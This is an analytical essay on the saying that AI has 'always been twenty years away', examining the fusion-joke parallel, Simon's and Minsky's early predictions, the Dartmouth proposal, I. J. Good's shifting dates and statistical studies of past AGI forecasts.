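# The argument that AI has always been twenty years away

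## What does the argument say?

People who say "AI has always been twenty years away" mean that researchers have expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do, within a couple of decades ever since the first computers, and that the expected date has kept moving later. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, wrote that in the 1940s people often expected such machines in about twenty years, and that the arrival date has since been "receding at a rate of one year per year". Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, treated the claim that AI is always 15 to 25 years away as a folk theorem. Recent versions use smaller numbers. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) complained that the industry never seems to reach the vast breakthroughs that are supposedly around the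 corner, and Chambers (2026), in *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*, expects AGI to stay 5 to 10 years away for good.

Critics of the claim that AGI is near argue that present forecasts deserve doubt because past ones failed. This is the failed-forecast argument. It has more than one form, and people draw quite different conclusions from it.

### The joke about fusion

The saying copies a joke about nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun and that physicists have been trying to use to generate electricity since the 1950s. The joke is that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. The earliest printed example in Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be* comes from BusinessWeek in 1990, where the physicist Robert Park repeated the line and added that the figure now seemed to be sixty. Popik traces the joke to an older quip that Brazil is the country of the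 future and always will be. Nobody seems to know who first applied it to fusion, and Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* reports an unsuccessful search for the answer. The number of years also varies between versions, and the New Statesman (2014) gives it as twenty.

The joke describes a pattern in what people have predicted ("thirty years away") and extends it into the future without giving a reason ("and always will be"). The failed-forecast argument is an attempt to supply that reason.

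Predicted dates for fusion have also slipped in more than one way. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, drew on sixty years in plasma physics for a gloomier version of the joke. He recalled that the reactor was ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, and thirty years away when they were thirty. Shutaro Takeda, a fusion researcher and co-founder of a fusion company, told Gizmodo of a more hopeful result. He had reviewed 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 and found that scientists' estimates of the wait for fusion had fallen over two decades from 28.3 years to 17.8.

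### Terms

A *timeline forecast* is a statement that gives a date, or a probability by a date, for AGI or something like it. "Machines will think one day" is not a timeline forecast, because it gives no date by which it could be checked. A forecast with a single date is easy to score once that date arrives, but a probability is harder to score. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that AI researchers' pooled answers gave a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2027 ends without such machines, that would not show that the forecast was wrong, because it gave that outcome a 90% chance.

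The *forecast distance* is the predicted year minus the year in which someone made the prediction. The 2047 figure dates from 2023, so its distance is 24 years. With this measure the fusion stories become simple arithmetic:

- If forecasters name the right year and stick to it, the distance shrinks by one every year and the date stands still.
- If the saying is literally true, the distance stays at twenty and the date recedes by one year per year.
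- On Turchi's account the distance equals the age of the programme. For a programme that began in 1950, the forecast of 1960 names 1970 and the forecast of 1980 names 2010, so the date recedes by two years for every year that passes.
- On Takeda's figures the distance fell by 10.5 years over two decades. The expected date therefore slipped by 9.5 years, or roughly half a year per year.

So a forecast can keep slipping while its object comes closer.

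Definitions of AGI differ widely. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Hanna and Bender's *The Myth of AGI* (2025), defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, requires more. In a January 2026 interview reprinted in Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), he wanted AGI to have every human cognitive capability, including the kind of invention that gave Einstein general relativity, as well as physical skill. Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia requires much less. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), he said that AGI had already arrived, meaning an AI agent that could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. The same forecast can therefore fail on one definition and succeed on another, so each forecast has to be read with the definition it uses.

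*High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is the term used in the large expert surveys. Grace and colleagues define it as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents to an earlier survey, whose questionnaire is reproduced in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), were told to consider whether such machines were feasible, not whether they had been adopted. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) use the same term for a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical human, which is a less demanding standard.

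The wording of a question can change a forecast more than technical progress does. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines that outperform humans at every task, the 50% date was 2047. When they asked about the full automation of every occupation, it was 2116, although a machine that can do every task would seem able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, attributes this gap of about 69 years to how the question is framed. The problem is worse when comparing a forecast from 1960 with one from 2026, because the early forecasters mostly weren't answering a standard question.

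An *AI winter* is a period in which funding for AI and interest in the field fall sharply after it fails to meet expectations. Bostrom writes that the first began in the mid-1970s, when it had become clear that many projects could not deliver what was initially promised. He says the second began around the end of the 1980s, after large national programmes in Japan, the United States and Europe missed their objectives.

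### Two forms of the argument

People who make this argument usually cite the forecasts of Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, and the proposal for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of many early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, counts one of Simon's among the most commonly quoted. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, use the Dartmouth proposal as one of their five case studies, and Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, begins her criticism of the whole idea of AI with it.

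What do these exhibits prove? One answer treats them as a track record. Muehlhauser had often met the view that people have over-hyped AI repeatedly, so that today's projections are probably too optimistic as well. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a list of such complaints by the researcher Katja Grace, who does not find them very compelling herself; among them is that AI researchers have always been optimistic and "continually proven wrong". In premises:

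1. Since the 1950s people have given dates for human-level AI, and every date that has come due has passed without it.
2. The people who give dates for AGI today are forecasters of the same kind.
3. The past accuracy of a kind of forecaster is a good guide to how far to trust the next forecast.
4. So today's forecasts of AGI deserve little weight.

The argument doesn't depend on how AI works or on why earlier predictions were wrong. A person who knew nothing about computers could make it from a list of names and dates. It relies heavily on premise 2, which puts Simon in 1960 and the head of an AI company in 2026 into one *reference class*, the set of past cases to which a new case is compared. Critics of the argument, unlike its defenders, will want to split that class.

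The conclusion is about whether to trust forecasts of AI. If past forecasts have always been wrong in no particular direction, a listener should ignore new ones, but has learned nothing about when AI will arrive. The view that Muehlhauser met goes a little further, because it holds that the forecasts always gave dates that were too early. On that reading, a listener should discount new forecasts and also move each date later. This needs a stronger version of premise 3, on which both the size and the direction of past errors carry over.

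The other form starts from a diagnosis:

1. Earlier forecasts of human-level AI failed because of some particular cause.
2. That cause still operates.
3. As long as it operates, and nothing new outweighs it, forecasts that put AGI close will fail.
4. So today's forecasts will fail too.

This form is bolder than the track-record form because it predicts failure, rather than only giving a reason to withhold trust. It can also work with fewer cases, since a single well-understood failure might be enough. But it requires identifying the cause, and there are several candidates, some involving the forecasters and others the machines.

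One explanation for why forecasts stay at about twenty years is ignorance. The roboticist Rodney Brooks compares AGI with space travel. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have argued convincingly either way about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon, because nobody yet knew the relevant facts about chemistry and gravity. On a planet twice the size of the Earth, such rockets might not have been able to put people into orbit. Brooks argues that, similarly, no one knows what the technology of human-level intelligence will look like, so no one can estimate how hard it will be to build. Open Philanthropy suggests that people who have no idea when AGI will arrive may generally say 10 to 50 years.

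Incentives are another explanation for why forecasters choose twenty years. Bostrom calls two decades a "sweet spot" for prophets of radical change, because it is near enough to hold attention but far enough away that a string of breakthroughs, now only vaguely imaginable, could have happened by then. It may also be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career, which limits the embarrassment of being wrong. There are also incentives to predict shorter dates. Fortune (2025) reports that many researchers regard the claims of AI company leaders as marketing spin, and notes that such predictions help to justify investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

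Another possible explanation is that the method is flawed. According to R&D World, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, told an audience at the Royal Society that he had heard for 25 years that a little more data would solve the problem next year. If neural networks have a defect that more data cannot fix, each new promise will fail as the last one did, even if the person making it is honest and well informed.

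What the argument implies about AI depends on why the critic thinks past forecasts failed. Ignorance can make a forecast too early or too late. Incentives skew it towards whatever date suits the forecaster, and that bias is not evidence about the machines. Only a defect in the method of building AI bears directly on what the machines will be able to do.

Fusion is an easier case for the diagnostic form because its researchers can say what is holding them up. The researchers who answered Gizmodo said they need materials that can survive extreme heat and radiation, a way to breed tritium fuel, a way to integrate many systems into one working plant, and money. Brooks complains that nobody can yet write such a list for AGI.

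Turchi suggests that optimism may drive predictions more than facts do until a technology has left its early, exploratory stage. This would apply to both fields, and it can end as a technology matures. His example is electric rocket propulsion. People told the same joke about it, that it was always thirty years away, and hundreds of spacecraft now use it. If Turchi's explanation is right, premise 2 depends on how far AI has developed.

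### Four conclusions

Both forms end with a claim about forecasts, but the writers who use them usually want to make a claim about AGI. There are at least four such claims, and the same writer often holds several, sometimes for reasons other than the old forecasts.

**AGI is not near.** Marcus says it will not come this decade. Others have a much longer period in mind. A page on scepticism about AGI on the discussion forum LessWrong quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as doubting that it will happen "in the next couple of centuries". To reach this conclusion from the forecasts' poor track record, one has to add that the forecasts were the main reason to expect AGI soon, so that little reason remains without them.

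**AGI will not come from the present method.** According to a New York Times article excerpted in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*, many scientists think that nobody will reach AGI without an idea that goes beyond today's neural networks. This conclusion needs the extra premise that the old forecasts failed because of a shortcoming in method that today's networks share. It is also separate from the claim about how near AGI is. The article says the new idea could arrive tomorrow, and its prediction of a delay rests on the further assumption that the industry would then need years to develop the idea.

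**AGI is not inevitable.** Hanna and Bender object to technology executives and investors who say their work is certain to end in AGI, when the term has no precise meaning and refers to no particular imminent technology. A technology that is late can still arrive, so this conclusion needs the premise that the missed dates show a fault in the goal itself, or in the idea that anyone must pursue it. The conclusion is weaker than the claim that AGI is impossible. Bostrom says outright that past overprediction does not show that AGI is impossible, and even Hofstadter allows that it might happen someday.

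**No one needs to prepare for AGI.** LessWrong cites two philosophers on this point. Daniel Dennett thought concern about AGI was an "imprudent pastime" that draws attention from more immediate threats, and Alfred Nordmann holds that ethical concern is too scarce to devote to unlikely futures. They need to assume that preparing isn't worthwhile at whatever odds of AGI remain, or that it can safely wait until the date is more certain. A cruder version uses the record of past predictions to discredit the people who give the warnings. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who finds their predictions wrong "nearly without exception".

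One can accept the first of these conclusions and reject the last. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, did something close to that. According to LessWrong, its members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly design ever better machines, and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They still thought more research was worthwhile on how to understand and verify what complex systems do.

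## What did Simon, Minsky and the Dartmouth proposal predict?

The quotations people usually cite for the track-record argument vary widely in how well they support it. Some are confident forecasts that failed. Others give no date, concern something much narrower than AGI, or may be a journalist's invention.

### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955, John McCarthy of Dartmouth, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories proposed the Dartmouth workshop. In a common retelling, they expected to solve AI in one summer.

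McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) made a more modest prediction in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for ten people for two months to find out how to get machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought that a well-chosen group working together for the summer could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems, so success with a single problem would have been enough.

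Most of the proposal is a list of seven research topics, and its tone is tentative. It suggests that creative thinking differs from competent but unimaginative thinking by some added randomness, but calls this a "clearly incomplete conjecture". It reports partial results on networks of artificial neurons and says more theory is needed. It is bolder about hardware, conceding that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions but arguing that the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of those machines.

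It's hard to say whether the summer workshop produced the "significant" advance its organizers hoped for, because "significant" isn't a measurable standard. Another group had begun to make progress on one of the proposal's problems before the workshop met. In January 1956 Herbert Simon told a class at Carnegie Tech in Pittsburgh that he had built a machine that could think, as Stewart (1994) recounts in *Herbert A. Simon*, an interview for the magazine Omni. The machine was the Logic Theorist, a computer program Simon had written with two colleagues to search for proofs of theorems in logic.

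McCarthy said at a conference in 2006 that the workshop hadn't lived up to his expectations, mainly because "AI is harder than we thought" (Muehlhauser 2016, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*). So he had probably hoped for more than he put in writing. The roboticist Hans Moravec claims that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. If Moravec is right, the retelling describes McCarthy's mood fairly well, but it is still wrong about the proposal, which contains no date for human-level AI and so isn't a timeline forecast.

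### Simon's ten-year predictions

Simon did give dates. On 14 November 1957 he spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, one of his two colleagues on the Logic Theorist, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

Operations research uses mathematics to plan things like production schedules. Simon told its practitioners that they had mostly dealt with well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, but that most decisions executives face are ill-structured. He thought computers could now start on these too, by using *heuristics*, rules of thumb that guide a search for a solution without guaranteeing one. He warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", according to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957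 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). His examples included a program that learned to tell two written characters apart, one that played a fair game of checkers, and his own theorem prover.

Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. When Stewart asked him in 1994 about AI researchers' rosy forecasts, he repeated his own in slightly different words.

| Subject | Simon in 1957 | Simon in 1994 |
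|---|---|---|
| Chess | A computer will be world champion, unless the rules bar it | A computer will be world champion |
| Mathematics | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | A computer will prove "a significant mathematical theorem" |
| Music | A computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | A computer will compose "music of aesthetic interest" |
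| Psychology | Most theories will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Most theories will be computer programs |

None of the four predictions is a forecast of AGI. Simon did make a claim about general ability in the talk, saying that "in a visible future" the problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Muehlhauser finds it unclear what Simon meant, but he thinks that, read next to the ten-year predictions, the remark sounds as if Simon expected highly general AI within a few decades. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody can score the claim because it has no date.

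Simon missed the date for chess by thirty years. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, and Scientific American describes it as the first machine to beat a reigning world champion in a six-game match. In 1994 Simon had told Stewart that he had been "off by a factor of four" and that the job would take 40 years instead of ten. Counting from 1957, this revised forecast gave the correct year. Simon said he had chosen the original date because he found the field so exciting that he expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came.

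The Los Angeles Times (2005) put more weight on Simon's mistake about how computers would win. In the 1950s he and Newell had written a chess program that played in a human way, with goals and a highly selective search. By 1994, on Simon's figures, the best chess computer could look at 50 million positions before a move, while grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred. Muehlhauser quotes Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recall that the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intellect. On that assumption, a computer chess champion would have been a long step towards AGI, but Deep Blue showed that a machine could win at chess without being good at much else.

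Simon told Stewart that his other three predictions had all come true by 1967, apart from a possible quibble over the word "most" in the one about psychology. This verdict depends heavily on the softer wording of 1994. He said he had played recordings of two computer-composed pieces from the University of Illinois to several professional musicians, without telling them what they were hearing, and that they had found the music aesthetically interesting. But he had told his audience in 1957 that a competent judge found the Illinois computer's music aesthetically interesting, so by the 1994 standard the prediction had come true before he made it. He had originally predicted that critics would find considerable value in such music, which is a harder standard to meet, and a listening session with a few musicians doesn't establish that.

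His claim about mathematics has a similar problem. The Logic Theorist looked for proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's foundational work on logic, which Simon picked because it happened to be on his shelf. Proving a theorem published decades earlier is an achievement, but it isn't discovering an important new one, and Simon gave Stewart no other example. Later success is also harder to date in mathematics than in chess, where there was a match with a final score. Mathematicians have to agree that a result is new and important, and somebody has to verify the proof.

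Simon's prediction that most psychological theories would take the form of programs rests on his view that a program which simulates human thought is a psychological theory, with the same standing as a system of differential equations in physics. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, who quote him on this, call it a bold claim for almost anyone but Simon. Even if one accepts it, only some psychological theories took that form, not most. Simon could name only one such program to Stewart, the General Problem Solver, and referred to "a number of others".

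So a strict reader would give the talk zero out of four by 1967, while Simon gave it three. In a 1998 email exchange about the chess prediction, Simon still called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998).

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted forecast is much broader. He wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often cite his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* for this sentence. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that lists failed and pending AI forecasts, also cites the book and gives the due date as 1985. But Muehlhauser found the sentence in a 1960 text, which makes the due date 1980. The forecast failed on either date, because machines still could not do all the work that people could.

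The surrounding passage affects the sentence's meaning more than the date does. Simon was asking how people and machines would divide work in twenty years. He thought this would depend on comparative advantage, with machines taking over the tasks at which they were relatively most productive and people keeping the rest. "Technologically", machines would be able to do anything, but "economically, men will retain their greatest comparative advantage" in jobs that call for flexible handling of rough surroundings. He listed some manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving that don't follow a set procedure, and face-to-face services. He expected people to be "somewhat less involved" in an organisation's daily work and somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that did it.

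Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been predicting HLMI or anything like it, since Simon thought people would keep a comparative advantage over machines in many areas.

This reason is weaker than it looks. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, explains that comparative advantage depends on who is relatively better at a task, not who is absolutely better. Suppose that in one hour a machine can check 100 invoices or clear two building plots, and a person can check 10 invoices or clear one plot. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up checking 50 invoices for each plot it clears, whereas the person gives up only 10. More therefore gets done when the person clears plots and the machine checks invoices. People can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines outperform them at every job, so Simon's list of jobs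 for people is compatible with machines that can do any work. Simon drew the distinction himself, writing "technologically" in one sentence and "economically" in the next.

Whether Simon was predicting HLMI depends on the definition. He expected employers to keep people in rough manual work, so he didn't expect machines to be cheaper than people at every task, as Grace and colleagues' definition requires. But a machine that can do "any work that a man can do" easily meets Müller and Bostrom's looser standard, and it would also count as AGI. Muehlhauser's doubt is therefore justified under the stricter definition, but Simon still forecast AGI by a specific date, and that forecast was wrong.

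The 1965 book helps to explain how Simon could expect such machines and still expect people to have jobs. According to Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), he begins by asking what happened to the horses, and then builds a small economic model. Making one unit of a good takes *a* units of labour at wage *w* and *b* units of capital at interest rate *r*. In equilibrium the costs add up to the price, which is set at 1:

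*wa* + (1 + *r*)*b* = 1

If an invention reduces *a* or *b* and the interest rate stays the same, the wage has to rise until the costs add up to 1 again. Simon concluded that as long as interest rates are constant, better technology can only raise real wages. This result assumes that production still needs some labour. If *a* is zero, the wage drops out of the equation, and the model doesn't determine what workers would earn.

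The passage is still odd if "any work" is meant literally, because someone who believed that machines would soon be able to do everything would probably expect working life to change more than "somewhat". Simon's forecasts about work have aged much better than his forecasts about AI. Langlois thinks that the predictions in Simon's 1960 essay *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?*, which describes the economy of 1985, "hold up remarkably well". Simon may have thought more about the economics than about the single sentence on technology, which he presents as something he has argued earlier.

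Few people who quote that sentence mention any of this. Boys Who Cried AI leaves out the comparative advantage. A column in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, leaves out both that and the twenty years, and asks whether Simon was right about everything except the timing.

### Minsky's three statements

In 1961 Minsky said he was very optimistic about machines that solve intellectual problems. "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence," he said, and he believed that Simon and his colleagues agreed. He was 33 at the time and died in 2016, so measured by his own life, the forecast covered 55 years. This was a forecast of AGI, and machines hadn't surpassed people when he died, but he said only that they "may", and he allowed much longer than twenty years.

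He was bolder about hardware. In a panel discussion the same year, he said it was possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704 could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas with a larger memory. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than the 704, a 1950s computer. The remark is close to the Dartmouth proposal, which Minsky co-wrote and which put the difficulty in the programming rather than the machines.

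In 1967 Minsky wrote he was convinced that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation isn't an exact number of years, but Boys Who Cried AI counts it as thirty, which puts the deadline in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. No machine then had anything like the range of abilities Minsky described. This is the best evidence among his statements for the track-record argument, because he wrote it himself, gave a rough deadline and expressed little doubt.

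In November 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in Life magazine about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. He reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then start to educate itself, reach genius level within months, and become incalculably powerful a few months after that. Darrach wrote that other researchers found the timetable somewhat wishful and often asked for 15 years instead, but all of them agreed such a machine would come.

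Minsky denied having made the three-to-eight-year prediction. The historian Daniel Crevier reports that Minsky denied it vehemently as soon as he saw the article, and issued a letter denouncing it. McCorduck, in her history of the field, describes a long rebuttal in which he denied quotations attributed to him. In an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". The timing of the first denial counts in his favour, because he made it in 1970, before he could have been embarrassed by the prediction's failure.

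Other researchers also complained about Darrach. McCorduck writes that the AI community felt it was the victim of "outright lies". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told her that Darrach described Shakey hurrying from office to office but had never seen a demonstration. The team was changing computer systems throughout his visit, Raphael explained. He also said many direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context".

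Muehlhauser lists several mistakes that don't depend on anyone's memory. Darrach spelled the robot's name "Shaky" throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment and basic instructions, could travel about the Moon for months without direction from Earth, gathering rocks and laying planks over crevices. According to Crevier, the robot "could barely negotiate straight corridors". A reporter who made these mistakes could also have misquoted someone. The same doubt applies to the colleagues who supposedly asked for 15 years, since Darrach is the source for them as well.

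It's less clear what Minsky believed in 1970. In the 1997 interview he said he had shared the "realism" of McCarthy, who joked that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing this view is a 1981 article, and the earliest for McCarthy saying something similar is from 1977, when he gave a range of five to 500 years and said that one would first need "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". Both men may have held this view in 1970, or they may have adopted it after the disappointments of the early 1970s and later misremembered when. What Minsky wrote in 1967 is much more confident than "four to four hundred years". His rebuttal might settle the question, but Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy.

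The "three to eight years" quotation attributed to Minsky is doubtful, though nobody has proved it false, and a fair account would mention that he denied saying it. Accounts often omit the denial. The list at Boys Who Cried AI, which includes forecasts made in 2026, attributes the quotation to Minsky and marks it as having failed in 1978, but doesn't mention his denial.

### More cautious contemporaries

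Not everyone agreed with Simon and Minsky. *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, a 1960 paper by the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, argued that people and computers would soon think together, with people setting the goals and machines doing the routine work. It cited an estimate by a study group for the US Air Force that machines alone wouldn't do much thinking or problem solving of military significance before 1980. Licklider wrote that this would leave perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it, though "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

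The Air Force estimate and Simon's sentence of the same year both have a forecast distance of twenty years, but the Air Force estimate concerns something much less ambitious and gives only the earliest date at which it might happen. Licklider's range is so wide that it hardly commits him to anything. A list of the dates alone would not show these differences.

Shannon fits the usual story less well, even though he was one of the four men who signed the Dartmouth proposal. At a 1961 panel, he said that attempts to simulate thought had met with only "qualified success" and that existing computers worked very little like the brain. Computers did one small operation at a time, and one wrong connection could make them fail, while the brain worked on many things at once and survived the loss of many parts. He suspected that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation would need a new type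 of computer, in which no single component had a simple function of its own. Designing it, he said, might lead to "something very difficult for humans to invent".

In 1963 Shannon expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years. He expected no spectacular results from simulated neurons in that time unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough, because the largest simulations had a few thousand neurons and the brain had billions. On what to do if machines became smarter than people, he said that bridge was "a long way in the future, if we ever have to cross it". Muehlhauser considers these expectations reasonable even in hindsight, and adds that Shannon's reputation was probably stronger at the time than Simon's or Minsky's.

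Outsiders could also resist the optimists. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, was on the 1961 panel too. McCarthy told him that his general picture of the field was almost completely false, and Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet on what the IBM 704 would eventually be able to do, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Muehlhauser thinks he might well have been swept up in the optimism at the time if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to optimists, but that after more than 40 hours of study he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce.

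It's hard to know how many researchers were on each side. Shannon described a chart on which his friend Ed Moore had arranged computer scientists by how closely they thought machines resembled the brain, from people who saw a computer as a glorified slide rule to people who believed it was already close to thinking. Muehlhauser doesn't know whether a copy survives. The published literature doesn't settle the question, because the vast majority of early AI papers give no opinion on how soon human-level machines would come. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write about it than optimists did. If two researchers out of ten expect AGI within twenty years and publish their dates, while the other eight have doubts and publish nothing, a historian who collects the dates will find only optimists.

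Researchers could also be optimistic without publishing a forecast. McCarthy seems to have had high hopes in the early years, but the evidence is Moravec's claim and McCarthy's own later remark about Dartmouth, not any date he published at the time. Only five of the 65 individual forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser examined come from the earliest AI scientists before 1971. The first expert survey he knows of dates from 1972, after Simon and Minsky had made all the predictions people remember them for.

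## Have forecasters always put human-level AI twenty years away?

Taken literally, the saying is easy to test because it combines two claims: that forecasters have always put human-level AI the same number of years away, and that this number is about twenty. The first could be true without the second, since the predicted date would still move one year later each year if forecasters had always said forty years.

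One of the earliest AI forecasts was for fifty years ahead, not twenty. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a person exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and judges whether it is a human or a machine. According to Armstrong and Sotala, he estimated that machines would pass 30% of the time by 2000.

### I. J. Good's dates

Following one person's forecasts over time is a cleaner test than comparing different people's, because differences between forecasters can't explain a change in the dates. Few early researchers gave enough dates for this, but the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good did, and Muehlhauser collected his forecasts.

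| Year | What Good expected | Date | Distance in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 | 20 (range 13 to 30) |
| 1962 | A machine that designs better machines and sets off an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", more probably than not | By 2000 | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years | 24 (range 14 to 34) |

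In 1962 Good also described a route to human-level AI. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend many times more to match a baby, and then a little more to match "the baby Newton". They would then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a better one. He guessed that all this would cost about half a billion dollars, give or take a factor of ten.

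Between 1962 and 1970, Good's date moved sixteen years later, so its distance grew from 16 to 24 years. The date moved twice as fast as the saying implies. Measured from 1959, it moved fifteen years in eleven, or about 1.4 years per year. Four forecasts are too few to establish a rate, especially as Good changed what he was forecasting. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is a lot more than a useful artificial brain.

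Someone who expects human-level AI in 1978 and sees little progress by 1970 ought to push the date back, so moving the date wasn't itself a mistake. Revisions suggest bias only when they keep going in the same direction, because a forecaster who noticed the pattern could have corrected for it in advance.

### Ninety-five dated forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala tested the saying against the predictions of many forecasters. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if a forecaster gave it a 50% probability. If someone predicted only a partial AI, or a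 superintelligent one, he used the date without adjusting it.

In this collection, 21 of the 62 forecasts by experts (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts (39%). Armstrong and Sotala found that this was the most common range in both groups, and called the experts' figure weak evidence that experts prefer it. But almost two thirds of all the forecasts fell outside the range. Forecasts were often fifty years apart, and seven forecasters named dates after 2100.

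Armstrong and Sotala were more troubled by how similar the predictions of experts and non-experts were. They suspected that both groups reach their dates through similar psychological processes, though they allowed that the experts might still be more accurate. Another possibility is that journalists get their dates from experts, which would make the two groups' predictions similar even if the experts knew something.

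Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, had named this the Maes-Garreau law. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a re-analysis of the collection by a research group that studies AI forecasts, found no sign of the pattern either. If the law were true, a 70-year-old should expect AI much sooner than a 30-year-old, but the correlation between a forecaster's age and the number of years until the predicted date was −0.017, practically zero.

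### Do failed forecasts look like new ones?

By 2012, 15 of the forecasts in the collection had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found that the number of years these 15 had given until human-level AI was spread much as it was in the whole collection. They inferred that recent forecasts may well suffer from the same biases and errors, which is the track-record argument.

AI Impacts, in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, rejects the inference because short forecasts come due first and so are over-represented among the failures. Suppose, to adapt an example from AI Impacts, that three people make forecasts in 1980, three in 1990 and three in 2000. Each time, one says ten years, one says twenty and one says thirty. If 2010 ends without human-level AI, all three forecasts from 1980 have failed, but only two from 1990 and one from 2000. The failures skew short,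 with three ten-year forecasts, two twenty-year forecasts and one thirty-year forecast, even though the mix of forecasts was the same each time.

The whole collection would have the same mix as the failures only if newer forecasters behaved differently from older ones. If nine more people made forecasts in 2010, six would have to say ten years, three twenty, and none thirty. So a close match suggests that forecasting habits have changed, which is the reverse of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded.

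AI Impacts also compared old and new forecasts directly and found them fairly similar, so the newer ones can't be assumed to be more reliable. Before making the comparison, it removed survey results, duplicates, forecasts that the same person had made less than ten years apart, and entries that weren't about general AI. It also added a few missing forecasts, for a total of 65.

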